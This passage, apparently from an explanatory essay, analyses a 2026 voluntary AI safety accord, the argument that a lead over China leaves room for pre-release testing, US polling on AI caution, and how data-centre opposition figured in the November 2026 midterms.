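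Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, defended the accord as a balance between regulation and the freedom companies need to innovate, including on safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of trusting companies so much to police themselves after the recent hacking incidents, and expected the consequences to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, called for legal liability, regulation and an end to the race that drives companies to take risks that fall on the public. Amodei, who had just signed the accord, said ways to address the risks were "still under discussion".

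As the accord stands, the critics have the better case. Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before. The accord may be most useful as a draft for legislation, because its text says that it "may make sense to codify these steps". Auditors hired this winter would also give Congress some evidence of what problems AI audits can find.

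### Whether a lead over China leaves room for caution

On the day of the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of a technology he said would be bigger than the industrial revolution, adding that "we're leading by a lot." He said the race with China would have a winner and a loser, with no second place.

Trump's claims about AI form an argument against regulation. If AI will matter more than any other technology, the country that leads in it will gain enormous wealth and military power. If China is the only serious rival, China gains whatever American companies lose. Rules that slow American companies therefore hurt the United States badly, even if they prevent some harm.

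But the larger the lead, the weaker this argument becomes. A country that is ahead "by a lot" can spend some time on testing without losing its lead. Trump had reason to see this, because he himself cited the lead as a reason not to act. China and the United States had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, and he said of working with China, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

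Defenders of his position can answer that the lead is smaller than he claims. It was about three months in released models in December, and a careless rule could use that up. They can also argue that the lead exists because American companies face so few rules, or that the country should save it for when AI begins to improve itself.

A 30-day review before release would set American AI companies back much less than a rule that slowed training. The review would delay each release by a month, but the company could train its next model while officials tested the finished one. The delay would stay at one month however many models went through, and Chinese developers who learn from American models would have to wait too. If slower training reduced the pace of American progress by 10% and China's pace did not change, the United States would lose about 1.2 months of its lead every year, and a three-month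 lead would be gone in two and a half years.

The longest American lead that Epoch AI measured was 14 months, in May 2024, when Biden's reporting rules were in force. This gives some support to the case for caution. The rules may still have slowed American companies, but the United States was clearly able to hold a wide lead while companies had to report safety tests. Its largest advantage is in compute, so local bans on data centres may threaten the lead more than audits do.

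Trump has not been consistent in his argument. On 29 September he promised that the government would not support calls for guardrails, but in November he said after meeting Xi that they had agreed on joint ones. The competitive objection would be much weaker if China accepted the same limits and each side could verify that the other was following them.

### What the polls found

Most Americans want more caution than Trump has offered. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* reports that 80% of adults in a 2025 Gallup poll put rules for AI safety and data security ahead of fast innovation. In the Pew survey that Tech Times UK cited, nearly two-thirds of respondents expected AI to lead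 to fewer jobs.

It is less clear from these answers what people want a government to do. Someone who wants AI to slow down may want a pause in training, fewer data centres or just fewer chatbots at work. Support for slowing down might also fall if the question mentioned China. But the majorities on safety are large enough that small changes in wording would probably not reverse them.

Opposition is strongest when people are asked about a particular building. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that seven in ten Americans told Gallup in May that they opposed an AI data centre in their own community. Trump predicted in September that data centres would become "very popular" once companies gave more money to local schools and helped lower energy costs.

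### What the November midterms can show

Opponents of data centre development won 40 of the 41 local ballot contests related to data centres on 3 November, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped them get built. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes.

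The same day, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Chow argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) that anger over data centres helped them in important races. PBS News reports in *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans.

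It is doubtful that AI decided many of these races, and the polls seem to conflict. In exit polls, a majority said that AI data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But in an NBC poll in October, only 3% had called data centres the most important issue, and AI came last, at 1%, when the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes. Both kinds of result can be right, because a voter who is furious about electricity bills may choose the cost of living as the top issue and still call data centres a major factor. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) makes this argument, although it also reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not.

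The defeated candidates are weak evidence too. Newsweek had rated every member of Congress on AI, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans it listed as defeated were "boosters". That figure means little without knowing how many Republican boosters won similarly close races. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by the AI industry's campaign groups lost. Many other Republicans lost too. In South Carolina, Senator Darline Graham received $4.5 million of AI money and lost to a Democrat whose advertisements called her "Data Center Darline". The money clearly gave her opponent a good slogan, but it is much harder to say whether she would have won without the money in a year when Trump was unpopular on almost everything.

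Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had become more sceptical of data centres before the election and lost anyway. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, warned against treating the local votes as a national mandate, because some places want the investment. The 41 contests were also not a random sample, since data centres usually become a ballot issue where people are already fighting over them.

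The local results are strong evidence that voters in those places did not want more data centres, but they show little about views on audits or model testing. Cygnal's survey is the best sign of support for tougher rules on the companies themselves. When asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers.

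Investors seem to have expected some change. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote, according to the Lawfare article. From January, Democrats can hold hearings and demand documents from AI companies and the officials who oversee the accord. But a bill needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, so he will probably decide whether the companies face binding federal rules before he leaves office in January 2029.
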